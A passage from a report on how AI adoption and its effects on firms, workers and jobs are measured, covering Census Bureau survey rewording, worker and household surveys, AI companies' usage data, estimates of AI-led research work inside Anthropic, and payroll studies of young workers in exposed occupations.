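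Allen shows that the rise from 10 to 17 per cent that followed varied a good deal by industry. In manufacturing the rate more than doubled, rising 7.5 points from about 5 to about 12 per cent. In professional services, which include law, accounting and consulting, it rose 10.6 points, from about 23 to about 33 per cent. Many manufacturers had evidently been using AI in the office and correctly answering no under the old wording.

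The St. Louis Fed economists had expected the new question to raise the figure much more. Across Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. Applying the European relationship to the 7 per cent of American firms that reported using AI in production early in 2025 gives 34 per cent for any purpose, about the same as the Netherlands. The share measured with the new question was half that. Starting from the 10 per cent reported in autumn 2025 raises the prediction to 45 per cent and widens the gap.

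The European survey's exclusion of firms with fewer than ten employees explains little of the difference, because the economists found that it has little effect on the American rate. They suspect that a list of eight technologies prompts more firms to say yes than a general question with a few examples. Both of the Census Bureau's AI supplements, which had more detailed questions, found higher rates. The American two-week limit may also contribute. If it misses one user in seven, as the past-week question does among workers, a rate of 34 per cent would fall to about 29.

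Another possibility is that the European ratio doesn't apply to the American question. European firms choose their uses of AI from a list that includes production, marketing and accounting. American firms had a single question, and a solicitor could easily have thought that everything in the office contributed to "producing services". In that case the 7 per cent already included uses that Europeans would have put under other headings, and multiplying it by five counts them twice. This would explain why the American rate rose by a factor of only 1.7 when the Bureau dropped the restriction to production. The 34 per cent is therefore a weak estimate of how many American firms use AI, though the rise is strong evidence that the old question missed many of them.

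### Bridging the break

The rewording left two American series that are not directly comparable. In 2023 the old question gave a rate of 3.7 per cent. To compare that with a recent figure, an analyst has to estimate the rate the new question would have given in 2023. Two simple methods are to multiply the old figure by the ratio at the break, 17/10, which gives 6.3 per cent, or to add the difference at the break, 7 points, which gives 10.7 per cent.

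In early October 2026 the rate of AI use was 24.6 per cent. If the 2023 rate was 6.3 per cent, AI use has almost quadrupled in about three years, doubling roughly every 19 months. If it was 10.7 per cent, use has grown 2.3 times, doubling roughly every 31 months. The same survey answers would therefore trigger an early warning rule that calls for an investigation whenever use doubles in under two years under one method but not the other.

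Scaling assumes that for every ten firms that used AI in production, there have always been seven that used it only for other things, such as drafting emails, while adding assumes that this second group has always been 7 per cent of all firms. Allen's industry figures allow a rough test of both methods. For manufacturing, scaling predicts a rate of 8 per cent under the new wording and adding predicts 12, and the actual rate was 12. For professional services, scaling predicts 38 per cent and adding predicts 30, and the actual rate was 33. Scaling also fails at high rates, since it would turn 60 per cent into 102.

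Adding therefore works better across industries at a single date. It probably works less well going back in time, because ChatGPT was less than a year old when the Bureau first asked, and it is hard to believe that 7 per cent of firms were already using AI only for office work. The right figure for 2023 is probably between the two, and a chart should show the whole range.

The break also left a gap of several weeks between the old and new series, because the Bureau collected no answers during the federal shutdown from 1 October to 13 November 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. Real growth during the gap can't have been large, since the old rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, or about half a point in six weeks. But the supplement started at the same time as the new series, and the first page of the questionnaire told firms to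 expect questions about AI, which may have changed which firms replied.

Splitting the sample between the two wordings for a time would have avoided most of this, because both halves would have faced the same economy, supplement and news. The survey was getting about 20,000 answers every two weeks. With 10,000 for each wording, a 7-point difference would have had a margin of error of just under one point, before allowing for the survey's weights. One round would have been enough for the national figure, and several rounds would have shown whether the difference varied between industries. Asking each firm both questions would have required fewer firms, but people who have just said no to one version tend to say no to the next.

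A split sample measures the break in the series only when the question changes, so it gives little evidence of what the new question would have found two years earlier. The office should therefore ask a small sample the old question from time to time, to see whether the difference in results is growing.

The Bureau can still partly reconstruct the answers to the old question. Its supplement lists 15 business functions, with the production of goods and the provision of services as separate entries. The firms that said yes to either are roughly those that would have said yes to the old question, although the supplement covers six months instead of two weeks.

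### Why more workers than firms reported using AI

For about two years, surveys of workers found that 35 to 40 per cent used AI on the job, while the main firm survey found that 5 to 7 per cent of businesses did. Some researchers concluded that firms were adopting AI slowly and that their employees were adopting it much faster. The St. Louis Fed economists call this disconnect "mostly illusory" and attribute it to the firm survey's narrow wording.

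Differences in wording and weighting explain much of the gap between firm and worker surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an employment-weighted rate of AI use of 32 per cent from the Census supplement, close to the 35 per cent of workers who had used generative AI in the past week.

The two figures should not be close, because the first counts everybody at an AI-using firm, whether or not they use AI themselves. If half the staff at those firms used it, the worker rate would be 16 per cent. The supplement also asked whether any employees had used AI for work tasks in the past six months, and 23 per cent of firms, with 41 per cent of the jobs, said yes. For this to agree with the 41 per cent of workers who say they use generative AI, every employee at those firms would have to use it and nobody anywhere else. Part of the difference arises because the business survey leaves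 out government offices. The rest means either that the people who answer for firms miss much of their colleagues' AI use, or that online surveys of workers attract too many AI users. The executive survey's 54 per cent for language models fits the worker figures better.

Some of the missing use appears in the supplement, where more firms reported employees using AI (23 per cent) than reported using AI in a business function (18 per cent). Unless the longer period accounts for the difference, employees in at least one firm in twenty were using AI without the firm counting itself as a user. Surveys in 2023 and 2024 also found employees using AI without their managers' knowledge or approval. Allen doubts that this is still a main cause of the discrepancy, because so many executives now report AI use.

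Worker surveys disagree with one another too, as the figures for the United States show:

| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Uses AI at work | 19% |
| Pew Research | 2025 | Uses AI at work | 21% |
| Hartley and colleagues | December 2025 | Uses AI at work | 36% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | Uses generative AI for the job | 41% |
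| Gallup | Early 2026 | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 50% |
| Census Bureau | 2026 | Uses AI on the job | 55% |

The share of workers using AI is very unlikely to have risen from 19 to 50 per cent between Gallup's two readings. The lower figure, which Goldschlag quotes without saying how often someone must use AI to be counted, probably covers only frequent users. The Real-Time Population Survey asks only "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so someone who tried it twice last spring might answer yes.

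Household surveys add to the confusion. In June 2025 the Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the previous two months, and 57 per cent said yes, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The same article opens by saying that 57 per cent of Americans have used AI tools. But if a teenager does her homework with a chatbot, both of her parents can truthfully answer yes without having used one themselves. Only 21 per cent of respondents reported that someone in the household used AI as an assistant for work.

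### Wide use, shallow use and time saved

Bick and colleagues have fairly strong evidence that generative AI use is widespread. The ten tasks where workers use it most account for only 22 per cent of all reported use. Managers and professionals use it most, especially in business, finance and computing. Adoption is lowest in personal services and in tasks involving manual work or direct contact with people or equipment. The ranking of tasks stayed stable over four survey rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, which suggests that workers were not answering at random.

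The economists also found that use is shallow. Two people with the same occupation who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it, so forecasts based on tasks alone will miss much of the variation. The survey shows each worker only the ten most important tasks for the occupation, so AI use on less important tasks goes unrecorded. A tick also doesn't show whether AI did a tenth of the task or nearly all of it.

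Firms also make limited use of AI. In the Census supplement, 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer of the 15 business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52 per cent of users), strategy and business development (45 per cent) and information technology (41 per cent). At 65 per cent of firms, employees used generative AI for no more than three kinds of task, most often writing, analysing documents and looking for information. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives themselves averaged about 1.5 hours of AI use a week. American employees who answered the same question reported about 1.8 hours.

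As the adoption rate nears its ceiling, the number of functions in which AI is used and the hours of use will matter more for early warning, because both can keep rising.

In August 2026 the Census Bureau published figures on how much time AI saves workers. According to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026), about 55 per cent of workers used AI on the job, and about a third of those said it cut the time they needed by one to two hours. The most common uses were searching for information or technical help (37 per cent), and writing and generating ideas (32 per cent each). An earlier estimate from the Real-Time Population Survey is similar. In late 2024, 27 per cent of workers had used generative AI at work in the past week, and the time they reported saving equalled 1.4 per cent of all workers' hours, or about two hours per user in a forty-hour week.

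Two surveys with different methods roughly agree, but both depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI. Few workers record how long their tasks take, and they may forget to count the time they spent checking the results. The answers also don't show what workers did with the time they saved, such as doing more work or taking longer breaks.

### The latest figures

In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of US firms used AI, up from 17.3 per cent a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). The Bureau reworded the question again in October, after an executive order renamed AI in official documents, but the rate barely moved (24.6, then 24.2, then 25.0 per cent). Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the last six rounds before this change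 and found that 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with five to nine and 23 per cent of those with one to four.

Firms have recently predicted their own use of AI well. The share using it reached 21.7 per cent by the end of June 2026, close to the 22 per cent that firms' answers had implied, although in early May they had seemed to be adopting it more slowly than planned. A July working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis reached a similar result, according to TechInformed (2026). In the last quarter of 2025 just over 20 per cent of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent did so in the second quarter of 2026. Firms were much too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14 per cent. The wording of the question may have made the recent predictions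 more accurate, since it is easier for firms to predict whether they will use AI in "any business function" than whether they will use it in production.

The St. Louis Fed economists' figures imply that about a fifth of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI for some purpose in 2025. Several national offices have since published results for 2026. In Finland, the rate rose by 17 points in a year to 55 per cent, and was 83 per cent among firms with at least 100 employees (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). In Latvia, it rose by 6.3 points to 18.5 per cent, with 63 per cent of large firms and 15 per cent of small ones using AI (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026). *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) compares countries from 2021 to 2025 and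 finds that small and medium-sized firms use AI less often than larger ones in all of them.

These figures are not comparable with the American 25 per cent, but the Finnish and Latvian ones are broadly comparable with each other because both offices take part in the common survey. Eurobarometer, a separate European Commission poll, found that 42 per cent of small and mid-size EU companies use AI "or algorithmic management", according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*. Algorithmic management means software that allocates or monitors work, so a firm with an automatic shift planner could answer yes.

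In September 2026 the Census Bureau asked for comments on further changes to its business survey, which Learn Laws summarises in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The bureau wants to repeat the AI supplement with small adjustments and publish supplement results more than once a year. It also wants to move three questions into the regular fortnightly questionnaire: one on the use of generative AI, one on AI's effect on the total number of employees, and a new one on its effect on new employees.

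A regular question about generative AI is overdue, and naming familiar products would help people recognise what they use. But to spare respondents, the Bureau plans to ask the three questions only of firms that have already said they use AI. In the supplement, firms that said they used AI in no business function were still asked about their employees' use, which is how the Bureau found more firms with AI-using employees than firms that said they used AI. Under the new plan, the florist who answers no to the general question would never see the one that mentions ChatGPT. Asking every firm the generative AI question, even in just one round out of six, would show how many firms use generative AI but answer no to the general question.

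## Using data that companies hold

Companies that sell AI or handle payments for it collect records as part of their business, so nobody has to remember what they did or decide whether it counts as AI. A florist who tells the Census Bureau that her firm doesn't use AI still leaves a record at OpenAI each time she writes an advert with ChatGPT. The records also arrive quickly. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, now samples conversations every day (Anthropic 2026). In the United States, questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April 2026, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. A survey every two weeks would have blurred this rise and fall.

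The drawback is that each company's data cover only part of the population, and that part differs from company to company. If a firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, none of the four measures below includes that use.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Conversations with Claude, sorted by task, and requests that firms' software sends to Claude | Everyone who uses a rival product |
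| OpenAI Signals | Consumer messages to ChatGPT per head, published as a ranking of countries | Rival products, business accounts, and the amount of use behind each rank |
| Microsoft AI User Share | Estimated share of working-age people who use AI sites, from Windows records | AI built into other software, and much of the use in Russia, Iran and China |
| Ramp AI Index | Share of Ramp's business customers that pay for AI | Free and personal accounts, AI bundled with other software, and firms that don't use Ramp |

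### Anthropic's and OpenAI's records

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) sampled one million conversations from Claude's consumer website for the September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. To protect users' privacy, they had a Claude model match each conversation to a work task in the O*NET database and label how the user had worked with Claude. "Automation" means that the user handed over a whole task, such as translating a document. "Augmentation" means that the user worked through a task with Claude, asked it to explain something or had it check their work. The share of conversations in which users simply gave an instruction and took the result rose from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months.

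The team also calculated a usage index for each country by dividing its share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Israel scored 7, Singapore 4.57 and India 0.27. The index is relative, so if Claude use doubled everywhere, no country's score would change. OpenAI's ranking has the same limitation.

When an AI model does the sorting, every new model can cause a break in series. Appel and colleagues had switched to a newer Claude model, so they also ran the latest conversations through the old one. The new model classified 49 per cent as automation and the old one 45 per cent. Such a break is much easier to measure than one in a survey, because the company can apply both methods to the same conversations with little extra work. In January Anthropic (2026) began asking Claude more questions about each anonymised transcript, including how complex the task was, how much freedom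 Claude had and whether it succeeded. The answer on success is a model's rating of its own work, and the user may disagree with it.

People's use of AI has also changed faster than the index. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24 to 19 per cent of conversations on its website since November. This was partly because programmers had moved to Claude Code, an agent that splits one job into many small requests, each of which the index labels as a separate task. By June, Anthropic had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully showed how people used AI. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. A measure that counts messages, as OpenAI's does, could therefore fall as people delegate more work.

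Since April 2026 Anthropic has also surveyed its users and linked the answers to their use of Claude. The linked sample has about 9,700 people, but only 12 per cent are women, and 30 per cent work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of employed Americans.

### How Microsoft estimates national rates

Microsoft tries to estimate the share of working-age people who use any company's AI products, starting with the usage records that Windows computers send back to it. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, which are easiest to follow with an invented country.

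1. **Find the share of Windows users who visit AI sites.** The researchers leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, who may do most of their computing elsewhere and would pull the figure down. Suppose the result is 40 per cent.
2. **Correct for people who don't share their data.** Where the share who agree to send records is below the global average, the researchers mix in the global rate of AI use. If it is half the average, each rate gets half the weight. With a global rate of 20 per cent, 40 becomes 30.
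3. **Adjust for access to computers.** They estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person and rescale it, so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the invented country gets 0.55, 30 per cent becomes 16.5.
4. **Add phones.** They multiply by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, or by the regional average if that ratio is unusually high. If the two kinds of traffic are equal, another 16.5 per cent use AI on a phone.
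5. **Remove the overlap.** The sum, 33 per cent, counts people who use both devices twice. The researchers assume that using AI on one device makes a person no likelier to use it on the other, so they subtract 16.5 per cent of 16.5 per cent, which leaves 30.3.

The last assumption matters a lot. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap between phone and computer users is probably larger, and expect this to make their figure slightly too high. But if everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the estimate for the invented country would be 16.5 per cent, little more than half the published rate.

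The second step makes early warning harder. If AI use among the invented country's Windows users doubled from 20 to 40 per cent while the global rate stayed at 20, the corrected figure would rise only to 30. The correction makes the estimates steadier by shrinking sudden local changes, in this case by half. It has the most effect in parts of Europe, where many people decline to share their data.

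The main advantage of Microsoft's measure is that it covers 147 economies, many of which have no comparable survey. It also picked up the jump in use after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025. By this measure, 15 per cent of working-age people worldwide used AI in mid-2025, including 26 per cent in the United States and 59 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. Israel had the highest Claude use per head that summer but ranked twelfth on Microsoft's list, so data on one company's customers can be a poor guide even to how countries rank.

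### Ramp's spending records

Ramp counts a customer as using AI if its spending records show a paid AI subscription or payments for direct access to a model. Goldschlag cites a study that used these data to show that businesses that relied on online marketplaces for freelancers spent less there as they spent more on AI, a pattern no adoption survey could reveal.

Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put AI adoption among Ramp's customers at 46.6 per cent in December 2025. About 37 per cent of customers paid OpenAI, 17 per cent paid Anthropic and 4 per cent paid Google. The figure for Google is probably too low, because many firms get its Gemini assistant at no extra charge with their office software. As more suppliers bundle AI this way, spending records will miss more of its use. The records can also overstate use, since a firm may pay for a subscription that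 nobody uses.

Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, had argued for nearly a year that the official rate was too low. The Census Bureau's new wording closed only part of the gap, leaving its figure at 18 per cent. Much of the remaining gap could come from Ramp's mix of customers. Suppose half of them are technology firms, of which 80 per cent pay for AI, and half are other firms, of which 16 per cent do. The rate among Ramp's customers is then 48 per cent. If technology firms make up only 5 per cent of all firms nationally, reweighting by industry lowers the rate to 19 per cent.

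These invented numbers illustrate why Goldschlag thinks the raw index cannot show national trends. Reweighting would only partly help, because even within one industry, a firm that manages its expenses with new software is probably more likely than other firms to buy AI.

### Why chat logs favour generic tasks

Records of conversations could help show which jobs AI is changing, but they differ from one another and from survey data. Bick and colleagues compared their survey of workers with published task counts from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. The ten most common tasks made up between 46 and 61 per cent of use in the chat data, compared with 22 per cent in the survey.

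The economists trace much of the disagreement to how classifiers sort chats. An O*NET task combines an activity with the purpose it serves in an occupation, but a classifier usually has the text of a chat and no information about the user's job. If a solicitor and a nurse each ask for help with the wording of a document, both requests look like editing. More than 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 per cent of workers are in occupations that include that task. For most people, editing is part of a larger task, such as drafting a contract or writing up research.

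The error matters because economists have used chat data to judge which occupations AI affects most. Two of the five measures behind the BLS's exposure categories also use records of Claude and Copilot. If both have this fault, the method doesn't remove it, since the median of two ranks is their average. Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activity, such as writing, and got similar results to OpenAI when they did. Anthropic's latest classifier partly does this by labelling what a conversation produced. Explanations made up 17 per cent of conversations, and documents and reports 15 per cent. Sorting chats this way is more reliable, but it no longer shows whose work is changing, so a statistical office would still need to ask workers.

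### Comparing countries with three companies' figures

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared the three AI companies' figures in *The Jagged Global Economy*. They estimated AI exposure for 141 countries from the mix of occupations in each, and tested whether exposure predicted use. It accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between countries in Claude use per head, 81 per cent in OpenAI's rankings and 61 per cent in Microsoft's rates.

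Three sources with different customers and methods all find more AI use where more people do office work, which is reassuring about the broad pattern. But once the researchers included national income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure added almost nothing. The sources may agree mainly because rich countries use most digital technologies more. Their agreement about which countries use more AI is also weak evidence that they would agree about when use in one country starts to rise quickly.

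The figures can't be combined into one. Anthropic's is a rate of use over one week in February 2026, OpenAI's is a rank for the whole of 2025, and Microsoft's is a share of people in the first quarter of 2026. The researchers could compare OpenAI's data only by ranking, and only for 88 countries.

### Effects inside AI companies

The first large effects of AI may appear at the companies that make it, because they have the best models before anyone else and their staff know how to use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Anthropic was producing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to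 read everything their agents wrote.

If Anthropic were in the Census Bureau's sample, its "yes" would count the same as a florist's in the firm-weighted rate. The Bureau also withholds results that could reveal what a particular firm reported, so it could hardly publish a table about two or three AI companies. According to Goldschlag, such withholding leaves about 28 per cent of the state-level figures from the Bureau's fortnightly survey missing.

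Wilmers and colleagues think that their company, Anthropic, could be a leading indicator for the economy. This is plausible for changes in how people work with agents, since Anthropic has sales and legal staff as other firms do. It is less plausible for hiring, because a fast-growing company may change whom it recruits for reasons unrelated to AI.

AI companies also matter because AI that speeds up AI research would bring forward every later effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks, which test what models can do, cannot show this speed-up, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier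 labs* reports this figure with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made the estimate. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. The rating scale follows work at the research institute Epoch AI, where Ho's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. In August more than 90 per cent of the work involved at least collaboration,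 and none was fully autonomous.

The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is probably less abrupt than it looks. If Claude was already doing nearly enough of many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past that threshold within months. Publishing the share of work at every level each month would show whether this happened. Claude also rated its own work. Outside researchers could check the ratings by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks.

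Anthropic did let METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, examine a related question. METR spent about 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But the company had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could disclose the removals and state its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

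### Bringing company data into official statistics

Voluntary agreement is the quickest way to get data from companies. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, several AI companies promised to publish statistics from anonymised usage data before the next summit, as Murugan and colleagues note. An agreement needs no new law, and the people who prepare the figures know the records well. But each company chooses what to count, which makes the results hard to compare, as the three sets of country figures show. A statistical office could make the published statistics much more useful by supplying a common template that includes, for example, the number of people in each country who used a product for work in the past week.

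A statistical office could also match AI companies' customer lists to its own register of firms. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share these lists under the strict privacy rules that already cover statistical records. The Census Bureau has done something similar with the names of firms on patents. The Bureau would find each buyer in its register, add the firm's size and industry, and link it to wage records to compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring elsewhere. It would publish only totals. Because the register also includes firms that don't buy AI, the Bureau could calculate the adoption rate for paid AI across all firms without relying on the few that answer its survey.

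Matching seems the best option for tracking firms, but it depends on most of the large sellers taking part. If only Anthropic took part, a firm that bought from OpenAI would look like a non-user, and the difference in hiring between users and non-users would seem smaller than it was. Firms that buy AI through a cloud provider or inside other software would be missing too, unless those suppliers joined. Matching would still miss employees' personal accounts, so the Bureau would also need to survey workers.

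A legal duty to report makes the most sense for activity inside AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies, and recommends carefully designed transparency measures. A law could make every large developer report the same indicators on the same dates. Only a few companies would have to comply, so the total burden would be small. Confidentiality rules make statistical offices poorly suited to publishing figures about individual companies, so the reports should probably go to a regulator, which could keep the details secret and publish a short summary for each company.

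A definition fixed in law can go out of date. Anthropic had to rework its index within a year because people had moved from chatting to delegating. The law should create the duty and let a public body revise the definitions. Companies would still have some room to decide whether a person or a model had "led" a piece of work, so the regulator would need the right to inspect a sample of the underlying records.

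### When a company stops publishing

Goldschlag warns that a firm can decide at any time that public statistics are no longer worth producing. It might be sold, change its products or dislike what the figures show. A survey run by a statistical office can lose its funding too, but the office keeps the old answers and the method, so it can restart the series. When a company stops, outsiders may have only the published totals, and they can't reconstruct what its classifier did. Other statistics that rely on the company's data are also affected. For example, the BLS would have to revise its exposure categories if it could no longer get records of how people use Claude and Copilot.

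A statistical office can prepare for losing a company's data while the company is still cooperating. An agreement could require several months' notice, a copy of the code and definitions, and a final period in which the company runs its measure alongside a replacement. The office could also survey a small sample of people about the same behaviour from the start, so that it knows how the two sources relate. In an early warning system, no alarm should depend on one company's figures alone. A missed publication date should prompt an inquiry, since a company may have most reason to stop publishing when its figures become alarming.

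## Measuring effects on jobs and pay

Nobody can observe how many people a firm would have employed without AI, so measuring AI's effect on jobs requires estimating that number. Managers can guess it, or economists can estimate it from workers whose jobs AI hardly affects or from similar firms that don't use AI. Asking managers is quick and cheap. Comparing firms is more convincing, but the best comparisons need records that only governments can link.

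### Asking managers

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026) reports the answers in *AI and Employment*.

| Supplement | Employment rose | Employment fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to February 2024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

The answers were similar for small and large firms, and weighting by employment made almost no difference. In every sector except information, which includes software and publishing, at least 92 per cent of firms reported no change.

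These figures are probably percentages of the firms that use AI, although *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives the decreases as 2 per cent of "firms". Only about 5 per cent of all firms used AI in the first round, so if 5.4 per cent of all firms had changed their headcount because of it, practically every user would have done so. On this reading, the second round found AI-related cuts at 2 per cent of the 18 per cent of firms that used AI, or about one in 280 of all firms.

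Estimating job losses from the share of firms that cut staff because of AI also requires knowing how many people those firms employ and how many jobs they cut. AI-using firms employ 32 per cent of workers. If 2 per cent of those workers were at firms that cut staff because of AI, and these firms cut 5 per cent of their jobs on average, the loss would be about three jobs in every 10,000, before counting jobs added at firms that grew. On these assumptions, AI's effect on jobs could be large only if managers were missing most of it.

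The figures may miss some of AI's effect on jobs, and that effect may grow. Among firms using AI, 44 per cent said that it supplemented work their employees already did, 10 per cent that it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 per cent that it introduced a new task. Nearly two-thirds had changed nothing about the business to use it. But among firms where AI had taken over tasks, the share saying it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4 to 7.1 per cent between the two rounds. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in adapting their operations to it, were also more likely to report job cuts. Once the Census economists had allowed for those two factors, employees' own use of AI for their tasks had no clear link with cuts. So the figures may be small mainly because few firms have reorganised around AI yet. Executives expect larger effects. According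 to Goldschlag, about nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on employment or productivity in the past three years, but only about four in ten expected none in the next three.

Firms' own estimates of how AI affects jobs become less reliable as AI becomes embedded in their work. An accounting firm might buy software to read invoices. After a month, the manager knows exactly which task the software has taken over. Three years later, the firm employs six fewer people, but it has also merged two offices, moved bookkeepers into advisory work and raised its prices. The manager can't tell how many of the six jobs were lost because of AI, and there may be no definite answer, since the firm might never have merged the offices without the software.

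The question misses two kinds of job loss. A manager who never advertises a junior post has no event to remember, and a firm that loses clients to a rival with better AI may cut staff while truthfully reporting that it uses none. The question also asks about total employment, so a firm that replaces two trainees with two experienced accountants would answer "no change". The Census Bureau's planned question about new employees should catch some of these cases, if managers can judge whom they would otherwise have hired.

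### Scoring occupations

Exposure scores are based on ratings of tasks rather than a manager's judgement. Many studies use the scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. For each task in the O*NET database, human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. In a common version, a task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is roughly the average over its tasks. An occupation with three tasks that score 1, four that score 0.5 and three that score 0 would score 0.5.

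Economists then compare how employment or pay has changed in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. They use the change in the low-scoring occupations to estimate what would have happened in the others without AI. This works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently.

The BLS categories, which combine five such measures, rate 206 of the 831 occupations as very highly exposed. The categories are relative, so they might not change if AI became able to do twice as much of every job. They don't distinguish work that AI takes over from work that it helps with. Like the measures behind them, they also treat an occupation as a bundle of independent tasks. If AI can do nine of a surveyor's ten tasks but the tenth must be done on site, the score will be very high even though the firm will still need a surveyor.

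The Bureau's own forecasts show that an occupation's score is a poor guide to whether its employment will grow or shrink. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), which introduced the categories, expects total US employment to grow by 3.5 per cent between 2025 and 2035. It expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 4.0 per cent and computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7.3 per cent, though both groups contain occupations in the top category. TechInformed picks out customer service representatives, whose numbers the Bureau expects to fall by 5 per cent, and web developers, whose numbers it expects to rise by nearly 4 per cent. The Bureau does not attribute every such decline to AI. It expects the number of telephone operators to fall by nearly 28 per cent as companies install automated phone systems.

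### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) is the best-known study to use exposure scores. It draws on monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, which cover millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. The records include job titles, which most government wage records lack, and the sample is large enough to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in particular occupations.

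"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" assigns each worker an occupation based on their job title and sorts the occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. For each age group, it compares the change in employment since late 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth. The calculation adjusts for each firm separately in each month, so a firm that lost a big customer and cut staff by a third in every occupation would not affect the measured gap. The version with data to September 2025 found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable.

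A relative decline can occur with little or no loss of jobs. Suppose a firm had 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed jobs, and now has 90 and 107. The ratio of exposed to unexposed workers has fallen from 1 to 0.84, a 16 per cent relative decline, but the firm employs only three fewer young people. Movement between the groups also counts twice, because a graduate who becomes a site supervisor when she can't get hired as an analyst lowers the exposed count and raises the unexposed one.

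The August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of firms with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at these firms has fallen by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

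The headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 per cent do not form a single series, because the first two came from the regression with adjustments for each firm and the third from a new measure. By the new measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by 4 points in eleven months. The economists prefer the new measure because it involves no modelling choices, but it also controls for nothing. They report that after they improved the way they match job titles to occupations, the estimates with firm adjustments were more sensitive than the raw figures. A statistical office would do better to publish both series at every update, so that readers could see whether they were diverging.

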